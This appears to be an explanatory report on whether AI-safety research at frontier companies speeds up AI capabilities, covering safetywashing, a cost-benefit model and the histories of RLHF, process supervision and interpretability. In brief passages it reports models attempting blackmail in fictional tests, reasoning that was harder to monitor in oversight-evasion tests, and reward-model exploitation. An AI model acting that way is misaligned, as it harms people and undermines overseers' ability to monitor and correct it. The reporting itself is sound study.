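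An outsider could probably have discovered that a model learns more from good reasons than from good behaviour alone. But they could not have started from Claude's base model, found the gap in its original safety data, tested the fix in Anthropic's own reinforcement-learning environments, or put it into the next Claude. For this project, inside access mattered most at the start, for diagnosing the problem, and at the end, for applying the fix.

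### Limits on the work

A new employee will usually spend most of their time working on someone else's research agenda. Chughtai thought this was fine for people who believed in the agenda, but a poor use of someone with a promising idea of their own. He noted that most of the promising agendas had begun outside the companies, which adopted them once they looked useful. Research on control, for example, started at Redwood Research. Someone who wants to start a new field like this may be better off in a PhD or at a small nonprofit, at least until the idea has produced results.

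Publishing is harder at a company than at a university. A paper may contain details that would help a competitor or an attacker, and the company's lawyers and communications staff get little credit for approving a useful paper but plenty of blame for letting a secret out. Releasing code or a model can be harder still. Chughtai also warned of safetywashing, in which a company presents work as safety progress when it mainly improves AI capabilities or the company's reputation.

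The rules on working with outsiders vary between teams, even within one company. When Chughtai wrote, Anthropic's interpretability team seldom collaborated with outsiders or discussed unpublished work, while its alignment science team and Google DeepMind's interpretability team were more open. Staff may also have to be careful about what they say in public, particularly about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Some of the pressure is informal, and an employee who supports a pause in AI development may keep quiet because of what their colleagues would think.

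A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the limits on communicating with outside organisations can be. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

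In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month could lead to dismissal the next, the remaining staff would have to guess what was allowed. OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It would not discuss the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

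Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. The November agreements suggest that it has not, but they make contact with outsiders more formal. Under its terms, for example, Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it declined.

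## How could a safety team's work make its company's AI more capable?

Rob Miles started AISafety.info, an interactive FAQ about existential risk from AI (*Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*). A careers page for newcomers on a test version of the site lists industry safety teams among the places where alignment researchers work, but tells readers to beware of joining one because the work "often leaks to non-safety parts of the organization", improves the technology and so does harm. The page also refers readers to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research career review*, which treats major AI labs as a normal place to do safety research, alongside universities and nonprofits.

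Safety work can't entirely avoid making a company's AI more capable, because a model that does what people want is a better product. The work can still do more good than harm, depending mostly on whether it makes dangerous outcomes less likely. If it does, a rough calculation suggests that the benefit usually exceeds the harm from faster progress, though probably by less inside a frontier AI company than across the field as a whole.

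### The argument in full

The careers page leaves out several steps. With these restored, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than today's, so building it sooner makes a catastrophe more likely.
2. Safety work inside a frontier AI company makes the company's models more capable, or brings their release forward.
3. This does more harm than the same work does good.
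4. If the researcher turned down the job, nobody equally good would do the same work instead.
5. Therefore, the researcher does net harm by taking the job.

People who agree that leakage happens can still reject the conclusion. They may doubt that slightly faster progress matters much, or think that the safety gains are large. Some reply that the company would hire somebody else anyway. This reply works only if the replacement would be worse in a way that matters, because if the replacement were equally good, a new recruit would cause no extra speed-up but would add no extra safety either. According to Joe Benton's *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), many safety staff believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

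Joe Rogero makes one of the fullest cases against joining in an essay that advises software engineers never to work at a frontier AI company. He objects that most of these companies' safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" without addressing the hardest parts of alignment, though he does not expect them to force safety recruits into capabilities work. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark studies and would like to see more of them, all else being equal. But the companies put far more effort into making AI powerful, and he expects them to use any safety result that helps with that. He also doubts that one more researcher would make much difference, and warns that a confidentiality agreement could stop an employee from taking an important insight elsewhere.

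One commenter on the essay replied that if alignment can be solved inside a frontier company, the benefit of working on it there will far outweigh any speed-up. According to another comment, a recruit who reduced the odds of solving the problem in time by as little as 0.0025 per cent would have done net harm. The threshold is so low because one person's contribution to success is also tiny. Nobody can measure effects that small directly, so the useful question is how the harm compares with the benefit, and that depends on how the leakage happens.

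### Methods that make a model safer and more useful

People use "capability" to mean both what a model could do at its best and what a customer can get it to do. Alignment training improves the second almost by definition. For example, a model may be able to repair a program but ignore half of the user's instructions. Training it to follow them lets it complete more tasks, even if it learns no new programming. RLHF is the standard example of this kind of training, and Rogero calls it a major breakthrough for marketable chatbots.

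Some safety methods may raise the limit of what a model can do. For instance, a system may need a detailed understanding of human psychology to infer people's values from examples of their behaviour, and it could use that understanding for many other purposes.

The attempt to automate alignment research is a clear current example. In 2023, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team later collapsed, but Jan Leike, who co-led it and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, still hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it well.

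Such a system could probably do capabilities research too. The trial-and-error procedure that Chen and colleagues' agents followed isn't specific to deception or flattery, so a company could replace the alignment benchmark with a programming one and keep the rest.

Supporters reply that companies will automate capabilities research whatever their safety teams do, and that safety research has to keep up. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes the fear that humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust". This reply is good if the safety team adapts research agents that somebody else has already built, but much less convincing if the team is the first to make them work.

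Other safety methods overlap less with capabilities work. The ethical advice in "Teaching Claude Why" seems unlikely to have improved Claude's mathematics, although it may have made Claude easier to trust with a company's email.

### Tools and data that other teams reuse

OpenAI's Alignment Oversight team runs tools that review code. A tool that can detect an agent sabotaging a program will presumably also detect many ordinary bugs. Passing on the results is part of the team's job, so "leakage" is a slightly misleading word for this.

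A safety team's tests can also help make a model more capable. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, for example, the team has to build difficult, realistic tasks and a reliable way to score them. A training team can then use the same tasks to improve the model, changing it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise the score. Rogero warns that companies can do this even with tests of dangerous capabilities.

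Researchers disagree more about interpretability. Critics argue that engineers will use tools for seeing what a network is computing to debug networks and build better ones. In one online exchange, a defender of the field asked for a single major advance that had depended on interpretability work. Another participant gave the example of Hyena Hierarchy, a network design that might handle much longer texts, because its paper cites interpretability research, including some of Anthropic's. The citations show only that the designers knew the research, and they might have found the design without it.

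The defender also suggested measuring a model's general ability and its safety before and after a change. If only the safety score improves, the change probably isn't making the model more capable. This check doesn't cover the tools the team built along the way, which other teams may still find useful.

### Advice to colleagues

Suppose an interpretability researcher mentions over lunch that a strange pattern in a model's activity comes from duplicated training documents. An engineer at the table removes the duplicates, and the next training run goes better. Nobody would record this as the safety team's contribution, so there is no good way to tell how often this happens.

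An AI agent like the one Karel D'Oosterlinck uses at OpenAI can search colleagues' written discussions. If safety staff post where such an agent can search, they may help a capabilities project without talking to anyone on it or knowing that it exists. A company could keep safety discussions separate, but its safety staff would then lose some of the contact with model builders that attracted them to the job.

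That contact may also do some good, because capabilities researchers would probably take AI's risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone worried about those risks than if they talked only to one another. It is much less certain that this ever changes a company's decisions.

### Moves to capabilities teams

Some people who enter the field through safety work go on to build more capable models. As one sign of this, Clay roughly estimates that 4.5 per cent of former fellows work at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, but the estimate does not separate out those who first worked on a safety team.

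In the best-known move, several OpenAI safety researchers left together to found Anthropic, which they presented as a more safety-conscious alternative. It now trains some of the world's most capable models. Critics say the founders added another competitor to the AI race. Defenders say it is better to have a careful company among the leaders than to leave the lead to careless ones.

People can also move into capabilities work without joining a company's safety team. Fellowships produce many more candidates than there are safety jobs, and a fellow who has learned to run experiments on language models is useful to capabilities teams as well as safety teams. In one forum discussion, a job-seeker who doubted they would find a safety job called working for an AI company one of the obvious alternatives.

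When an engineer leaves a capabilities team for a safety job, such as OpenAI's Agent Safety post, capabilities work loses some skill, which counts in favour of company safety teams. The companies don't seem to publish figures on internal transfers, so it is unknown whether more people move in this direction or from safety to capabilities.

One argument for joining is that staff who leave the company take their experience to other employers. Rogero finds this unconvincing. He says the hiring standard is now so high that anyone who gets an offer could probably do good research elsewhere already. He also thinks the companies' hectic teams and limited mentoring make them poor places to learn.

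### Safety work that helps a product reach the market

A safety team can help its company release a model sooner without making the model more capable. If a cleaning robot occasionally killed a baby, nobody would buy it, so its maker would pay for safety research. Once the research fixed the fault, the robot would sell well, and the maker would use the money to build a much more capable machine. If the same safety methods still worked on that machine, the research would have done only good. But they might fail suddenly once a machine is clever enough to recognise when people are testing it. In that case, the company's earlier safe products would have encouraged it to release a dangerous machine.

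Companies may also accept more risk than the public would, because they would suffer only a small part of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe. Suppose a company will accept at most a 2 per cent chance that a model causes a disaster, and the current version has a 5 per cent chance. Its safety staff reduce the risk to 1.5 per cent, so the company releases the model. The public now faces a 1.5 per cent risk from a model that would otherwise not have been released. But if the company had been willing to release the model at 5 per cent, the same work would have reduced the public's risk by 3.5 percentage points.

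OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, so better work on those faults could have brought the release forward. Anthropic, by contrast, released the Claude 4 models even though its researchers had found that they attempted blackmail in fictional scenarios. Fixing this earlier would probably have made them safer without changing the release date much.

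In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a release until somebody solves it. An "illegible" problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may release the AI without solving it. Dai argues that solving a legible problem mainly brings forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He concludes that working on legible problems has low or even negative value.

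A commenter objected that companies will release powerful AI despite obvious problems, unless the signs of danger are almost impossible to explain away. The release of Claude 4 partly supports this objection, although Anthropic's leaders may have thought that behaviour in invented scenarios was not serious enough to justify a delay.

Some critics even argue that safety staff do harm by preventing small public failures, because governments tend to act only after a visible failure. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, gave companies stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. This argument seems a poor reason to refuse a job, because small failures can hurt people and a company may respond to one by fixing only the symptom. Outside researchers also prevent public failures when they find faults before release, so the argument is not a reason to avoid AI companies in particular.

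Good behaviour is also a selling point. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable and best-aligned model. In one internal test of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026). A business deciding whether to let an agent use its computers would care about that figure. But OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. Customers are less likely to notice that problem, and it could matter more in a future model that was trying to deceive them.

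In his October letter, Bengio accepted that people have real reasons to stay at a frontier company, including its information and resources. But he argued that company safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, companies may neglect safety work that would delay a product in favour of work that helps sell it.

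### Safetywashing

A company can also benefit from presenting work that achieves very little as safety progress, which is the safetywashing Chughtai warned about. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen fears that AI companies use alignment work to look responsible, which helps them avoid stricter laws and attract idealistic engineers. An employee can contribute to this by improving the company's reputation, even if no research results leak.

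Ellen's post grew out of a complaint to 80,000 Hours, whose job board advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some had little to do with safety, such as an IT support job at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings but rejected the general argument, replying that working at such a company, even in a non-safety role, could be the best career step for some of its readers. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* argues for this partly on the grounds that a responsible company could lead the industry towards better safety practices.

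IT support is much harder to defend than safety research, because it helps the whole company, including its capabilities teams, and does nothing directly for alignment. Anyone who takes such a job for the sake of safety has to believe that the company's success is good for the world or that the experience will lead to something better.

A reader asked Ellen whether he would prefer these companies to spend less on safety. Ellen said he would rather they didn't hire for nearly ceremonial posts and openly admitted that they were scaling recklessly. The reader replied that it was far from obvious that company safety research was ceremonial. Later evidence supports the reader in at least one case, since the methods from "Teaching Claude Why" went into Anthropic's production models.

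Researchers can safetywash by accident if they rely on a poor measure of safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks with the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Scores on many of the benchmarks closely tracked general capabilities. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its "safety" score rise and announce progress without having done any safety research.

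The study shows that more capable models do better on some safety tests anyway, so part of the apparent benefit of safety research may be an illusion. It does not show that safety research makes models more capable, but it still helps the critics, because a smaller benefit is less likely to outweigh any harm from leakage. The study recommends aiming for "differential safety progress", meaning technical changes that improve a system's safety disproportionately more than its other qualities. However, a benchmark that doesn't correlate with capabilities isn't necessarily good, since a meaningless test might not correlate with them either.

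### Comparing the harm with the benefit

One participant in an online debate about these side effects proposed a simple model with three numbers.

- **A** is the number of researchers working on existential safety, as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter suggested 1 or 10 per cent, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
- **B** is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10 per cent.
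- **C** is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The commenter guessed 10.

The harm as a share of the benefit is then A × B × C, which comes to between 1 and 10 per cent.

For example, suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. One more safety researcher would speed up safety research by 1 per cent. If that person also contributed a tenth as much to capabilities as a typical capabilities researcher, they would speed up capabilities by about 0.001 per cent. If speeding up capabilities by a given percentage does 10 times as much harm as the same speedup in safety research does good, the harm is equivalent to 0.01 per cent, or one hundredth of the benefit. If 1,000 of the 10,000 already worked on safety, one more would speed up safety research by only 0.1 per cent, and the harm would be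 a tenth of the benefit.

The commenter thought the true figure was nearer 1 per cent. In the model, only AI research brings powerful AI closer, but better chips, experience with products and a growing skilled workforce do so too. The commenter credited research with less than 30 per cent of the total progress. If avoiding every topic that might leak meant giving up 30 per cent of possible topics, safety researchers would crowd into the rest and lose much more than 30 per cent of the value of their work.

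The range for A is reasonable. Transformer reports that about 100 people were working full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many by 2025, still a small fraction of AI research. Glass.ai estimated that safety staff made up about 3 per cent of employees at four frontier companies, though many of the other employees are not researchers. Computing power may be a better measure now that agents do so much of the work. Safety's share of computing power at Anthropic was 6 per cent in the one week the company disclosed.

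The guess for B is much less secure. The commenter believed that many people in AI safety would put it at about 100 per cent, and at 1,000 per cent for good alignment work. With C at 10, the results are very different:

| Safety's share of research (A) | Harm if B is 10% | Harm if B is 100% | Harm if B is 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of the benefit | 10% | 100% |
| 6% | 6% | 60% | 600% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

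B varies by job. It may be close to zero for someone who proves theorems about idealised agents. It is plausibly 100 per cent for someone who improves the training of commercial agents, and it could be higher still for the first team to build a reliable automated researcher. The commenter was estimating an average across safety projects. B is probably higher inside a frontier company, where colleagues can use tools and advice immediately.

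C has probably risen too. The commenter expected it to grow as the rest of the world began to prepare for AI, because each lost month would then mean losing more useful work outside safety research. Since 2025, Canada and Germany have committed money to LawZero, and outside evaluators have gained much better access to the companies. If C is now 30, every figure in the table triples. With A at 6 per cent, harm would then equal benefit when B is about 56 per cent, compared with about 167 per cent when C is 10.

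The model also assumes that adding people speeds up safety research. Some critics believe that alignment research has to proceed step by step, while a company can divide capabilities work among many people. If they are right, an extra safety researcher adds less than the model implies. The commenter rejected this view and said its proponents had offered little evidence for it.

This leaves out early releases and the value of a good reputation. More importantly, the calculation assumes that safety research makes AI safer. If the research achieves nothing, any leakage makes it harmful. As the commenter pointed out, the real objection in that case is that the research doesn't work, and arguing about side effects obscures this. Much of Rogero's case is an objection of this kind, because he thinks no company is on track to solve the hard problems. Someone who agrees with him has little reason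 to join a safety team, even if there is no leakage.

### Objections that also apply outside companies

Several of these objections apply equally to researchers who have never worked for an AI company.

| Route | Does it require an employee? | Can published work have the same effect? |
|---|---|---|
| A method that makes models safer and more useful | No, though an employee can apply it sooner | Yes, at every company that adopts it |
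| Reused tools and data | Only if they are internal | Yes, if the researcher releases them |
| Advice to colleagues | Usually, though embedded evaluators could give it | Not in the same informal way |
| Moves to capabilities teams | No | No, but fellowships and universities also train people who move |
| Making a product fit to release | Usually, because somebody has to change the model | Yes, if the company uses the result |
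| Improving the company's reputation | No, but employment makes it more likely | Yes, if outsiders praise or endorse the company |

Rogero suggests several alternatives to working at a frontier company, including METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Some of the same criticism applies to them. If METR or Apollo finds a fault in one of OpenAI's unfinished models, OpenAI can repair it and have a better product to sell. Redwood's research on control could make companies more willing to use agents that they don't fully trust.

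Publication can spread the effect further, because all of a company's competitors can use a published method, whereas the company may keep an employee's method to itself. Outsiders also save a company money when they do work it would otherwise have paid for, although safety budgets are so small that this probably makes little difference. Keeping results secret is seldom a good answer, because other safety researchers cannot check them or build on them. If a result would be dangerous to share, it is usually better to choose a different project.

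Theory can do harm too, though it may seem the safest choice. Companies have little reason to pay for abstract work that all their competitors could use, so a theorist outside the companies is more likely to produce something that would not otherwise exist, whether it helps or does harm. If a theorist supplied the missing idea that made a dangerous system profitable, nobody else might have found it for years.

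The objections that apply mainly to companies are that safety researchers have daily contact with capabilities teams, face pressure to serve the next product, and improve their employer's reputation. Researchers with these worries can sensibly prefer a university or nonprofit. But the worry that a particular training method will make AI more capable is a reason not to develop it anywhere.

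## What does the record show about safety research raising capabilities?

RLHF is the clearest case of safety research raising capabilities. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it, OpenAI's Alignment team applied it to language models, and OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT, which helped set off a boom in AI investment. The other cases that critics cite are weaker. The best-known work on rewarding correct reasoning steps came from a team that wanted models to do mathematics better, and the designers who borrowed from interpretability research worked outside the company that published it. Safety work that makes AI agents reliable enough to do AI research could matter more than any of these, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

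### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes in ways that earn it more. This suits a video game with a score, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by asking people to compare examples of behaviour:

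1. The system tries a task, such as playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which clip people will prefer.
4. The system trains to get high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

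The reward model gives each clip a score. If the two scores are A and B, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is e^A / (e^A + e^B). Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

This made it practical to train systems using human judgement. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They had to keep giving feedback throughout training, because otherwise the system could exploit flaws in the reward model.

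*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on 31,000 customer prompts to get higher scores from the reward model. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

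### Why safety researchers developed it

The 2017 paper had six authors, three from OpenAI and three from DeepMind. It presented the method partly as a response to the worry that AI systems would pursue goals different from those people intended.

Paul Christiano, the lead author, later explained his motives more fully in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He wrote that he had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people cannot judge every action well and a deceptive system could behave well until it was too late to stop it. But most researchers he spoke to thought that training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they had no interest in these deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic version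 working so that people would start on the deeper problems.

Christiano and colleagues listed about a decade of earlier work on learning from human preferences, most of it by academics, and said they followed the same basic approach as two of those papers. Their main contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks. Someone else would surely have done this eventually, but we don't know how soon.

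Work on language models came next and went more slowly than Christiano had hoped. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving had joined OpenAI that year and wanted to move on from RLHF to debate. He started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which improved RLHF until it seemed ready for products. Some members began using it in products, and Ryan Lowe eventually led that work in a separate team.

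### What InstructGPT measured

Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had not used in training. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time.

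The extra training took very little computing power. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second), compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3 originally. That is less than 2 per cent, though it leaves out the cost of the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase". They suggested that, for OpenAI's customers, spending on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. The safety researchers themselves, rather than a capabilities team, pointed out the commercial value of this work.

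The comparison measured which outputs people preferred, not the most that each model could do. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt reduced the rate at which people preferred InstructGPT from 85 to 71 per cent. Part of the gain therefore came from making existing abilities easier to use.

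RLHF at first made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this loss of performance an "alignment tax" and recovered most of it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in.

InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for it. Training a model to follow instructions can also make it more likely to follow harmful ones, which is one reason companies had to do more safety work afterwards.

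### ChatGPT and the dispute over how much RLHF mattered

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS analysis quoted in the discussion of Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He published the post that month, and much of the argument that followed was about how much his work had contributed to ChatGPT's success.

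In defence of RLHF, Christiano argued that it was not very important to companies' income at the time. He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. He added that avoiding it would only have hidden how capable the models were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later.

His main critic in the comments found this hard to accept so soon after ChatGPT's launch. The critic saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic also doubted that others were about to develop RLHF, because about a year and a half after GPT-3 appeared (by the critic's count;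 it was nearly two and a half), the only other company with a similar training process was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because of other factors. OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, made it easy for anyone to try, and launched it before the public realised how much language models had improved. The underlying model was also better than the original GPT-3. He thought ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

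OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model. Christiano described the difference between them as real but modest. The two models may also have had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. One user, however, had found text-davinci-002's dialogue unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out.

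The critic's other example was "Sydney", the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and that became notorious for its hostility towards users. If Microsoft had trained it only on example conversations, its behaviour would suggest that chatbots needed RLHF to be viable products. The argument is reasonable, but it relied on a blogger's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model.

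The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than they first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including large companies' internal spending, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He put the overall effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the same amount of average AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives roughly three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse, which is not part of this calculation.

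These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, of which RLHF was only one part. Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including some early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also guessed that this put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top 10.

Another commenter argued that the work could not have been good, because if others would have developed RLHF anyway, it made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that nearly all research matters by making something happen sooner, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. His logic is right, but it also limits his defence, since the more certain it was that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, the smaller the benefit he can claim for doing it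 early.

RLHF probably did make a chatbot much easier to sell, as the critic argued, but Christiano was probably right that it wasn't enough by itself. DeepMind staff helped write the 2017 paper, yet neither DeepMind nor Google launched a comparable public chatbot before OpenAI did. In a separate discussion, Christiano pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and had used it for research without publicising it. He thought critics should object to the launch more than to the research. But safety researchers seldom control whether their company launches a product, so anyone developing such a method has to allow for a possible launch.

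RLHF has since become a standard part of training chatbots, but it has not been the main source of every later advance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how training against a reward model for helpfulness could damage performance on difficult reasoning, because the language model learned to get high scores from the reward model instead. To train reasoning, DeepSeek relied mainly on tasks whose answers a program could check.

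### Rewarding correct reasoning steps

"Outcome supervision" rewards a language model only for its final answer, so the model may learn bad reasoning that still gets the right answer, such as making two mistakes that cancel out. "Process supervision" instead rewards each correct step.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and paid people to mark each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They used the resulting 800,000 labels to train a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities. A five-step solution with a probability of 0.95 for every step would score 0.77, but if one step's probability were 0.2 instead, the score would fall to 0.16.

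The researchers then had GPT-4 write many solutions to each of 500 test problems and chose the highest-scoring solution to each. With process supervision, the chosen answer was correct 78.2 per cent of the time. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (Lightman, 2023), a talk about the work, gives 72.4 per cent for outcome supervision and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer.

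The researchers had trained the two reward models on different sets of solutions, so they repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data. Process supervision still did better. Earlier work had found little difference between the two methods on primary-school arithmetic, so the advantage may depend on how hard the problems are.

Lightman described the result as a possible "negative alignment tax". A model that reasons in steps people can follow and approve is easier to supervise, and in this case it was also better at mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists process supervision among cheap ways to improve an existing model, and reports a relative gain of about 8 per cent, from 72.4 to 78.2, or about 6 percentage points.

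This study is better described as capabilities research that also offered something to alignment, though critics of safety work sometimes cite it as safety research that leaked into capabilities. Lightman belonged to a team called MathGen, which focused on making language models better at hard reasoning, and he turned to alignment only near the end of his talk. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, was one of the study's ten authors, though.

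The paper's link to later reasoning models is also uncertain. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's list of o1 contributors names four of the paper's ten authors (Lightman, Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever) as "foundational" contributors and a fifth, Bowen Baker, elsewhere. The MathGen team also later worked on other projects. Alexander Wei told Scientific American that he was on the team when he and his colleagues built the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

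The overlap in staff shows that people took their experience from one project to the next, but not that o1 learned from rewards for individual steps. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to settle that question. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes o1 more generally as combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning that produced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

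DeepSeek's experience suggests that step-by-step rewards were not necessary. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company tried them early on and abandoned them. In general reasoning, it was hard to define a single step and harder to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The language model also learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers and a required format, and got a strong reasoning model.

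There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, the extra data needed to learn from outcomes rather than individual steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps. That amount can still be large in practice, so the theorem doesn't make labels for individual steps useless.

OpenAI released the labels to the public, and researchers still use them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports experiments with the labels in which language models learned to get high rewards for empty or nonsensical answers, or for putting a whole solution into one long step. Process supervision has therefore been useful to later researchers, but it isn't clear that it came from safety research or that it was the key to reasoning models.

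### Interpretability and new architectures

The best evidence that interpretability has helped capabilities comes from attempts to replace parts of the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models. Transformers use attention, which compares every word in a text with the words before it and requires a lot of computation when texts are long.

Interpretability researchers at Anthropic found that transformers contain "induction heads", components that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Mrs". The researchers argued that this simple mechanism accounts for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

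People designing networks that need less computation used the finding as a test. In late 2022 a group of mostly Stanford researchers published a design called H3. They had noticed that existing alternatives to attention did badly on small artificial tasks, one of them based on induction heads, and they added components to fix this. A few months later, some of the same researchers published Hyena, the design mentioned in the previous section. Versions of these ideas have since appeared in some commercial language models, usually alongside ordinary attention.

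Here interpretability helped the designers see what their networks lacked, rather than just being cited. They might have found the weakness without it, since they also used an older memory test that did not come from safety research. It is also hard to say how much the resulting designs have sped up AI, because the leading models still rely heavily on attention.

How the finding spread matters more to anyone considering a job. Anthropic published it and academics outside the company used it, so an interpretability researcher at a university could have had the same effect.

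### Safety benchmarks that follow general capability

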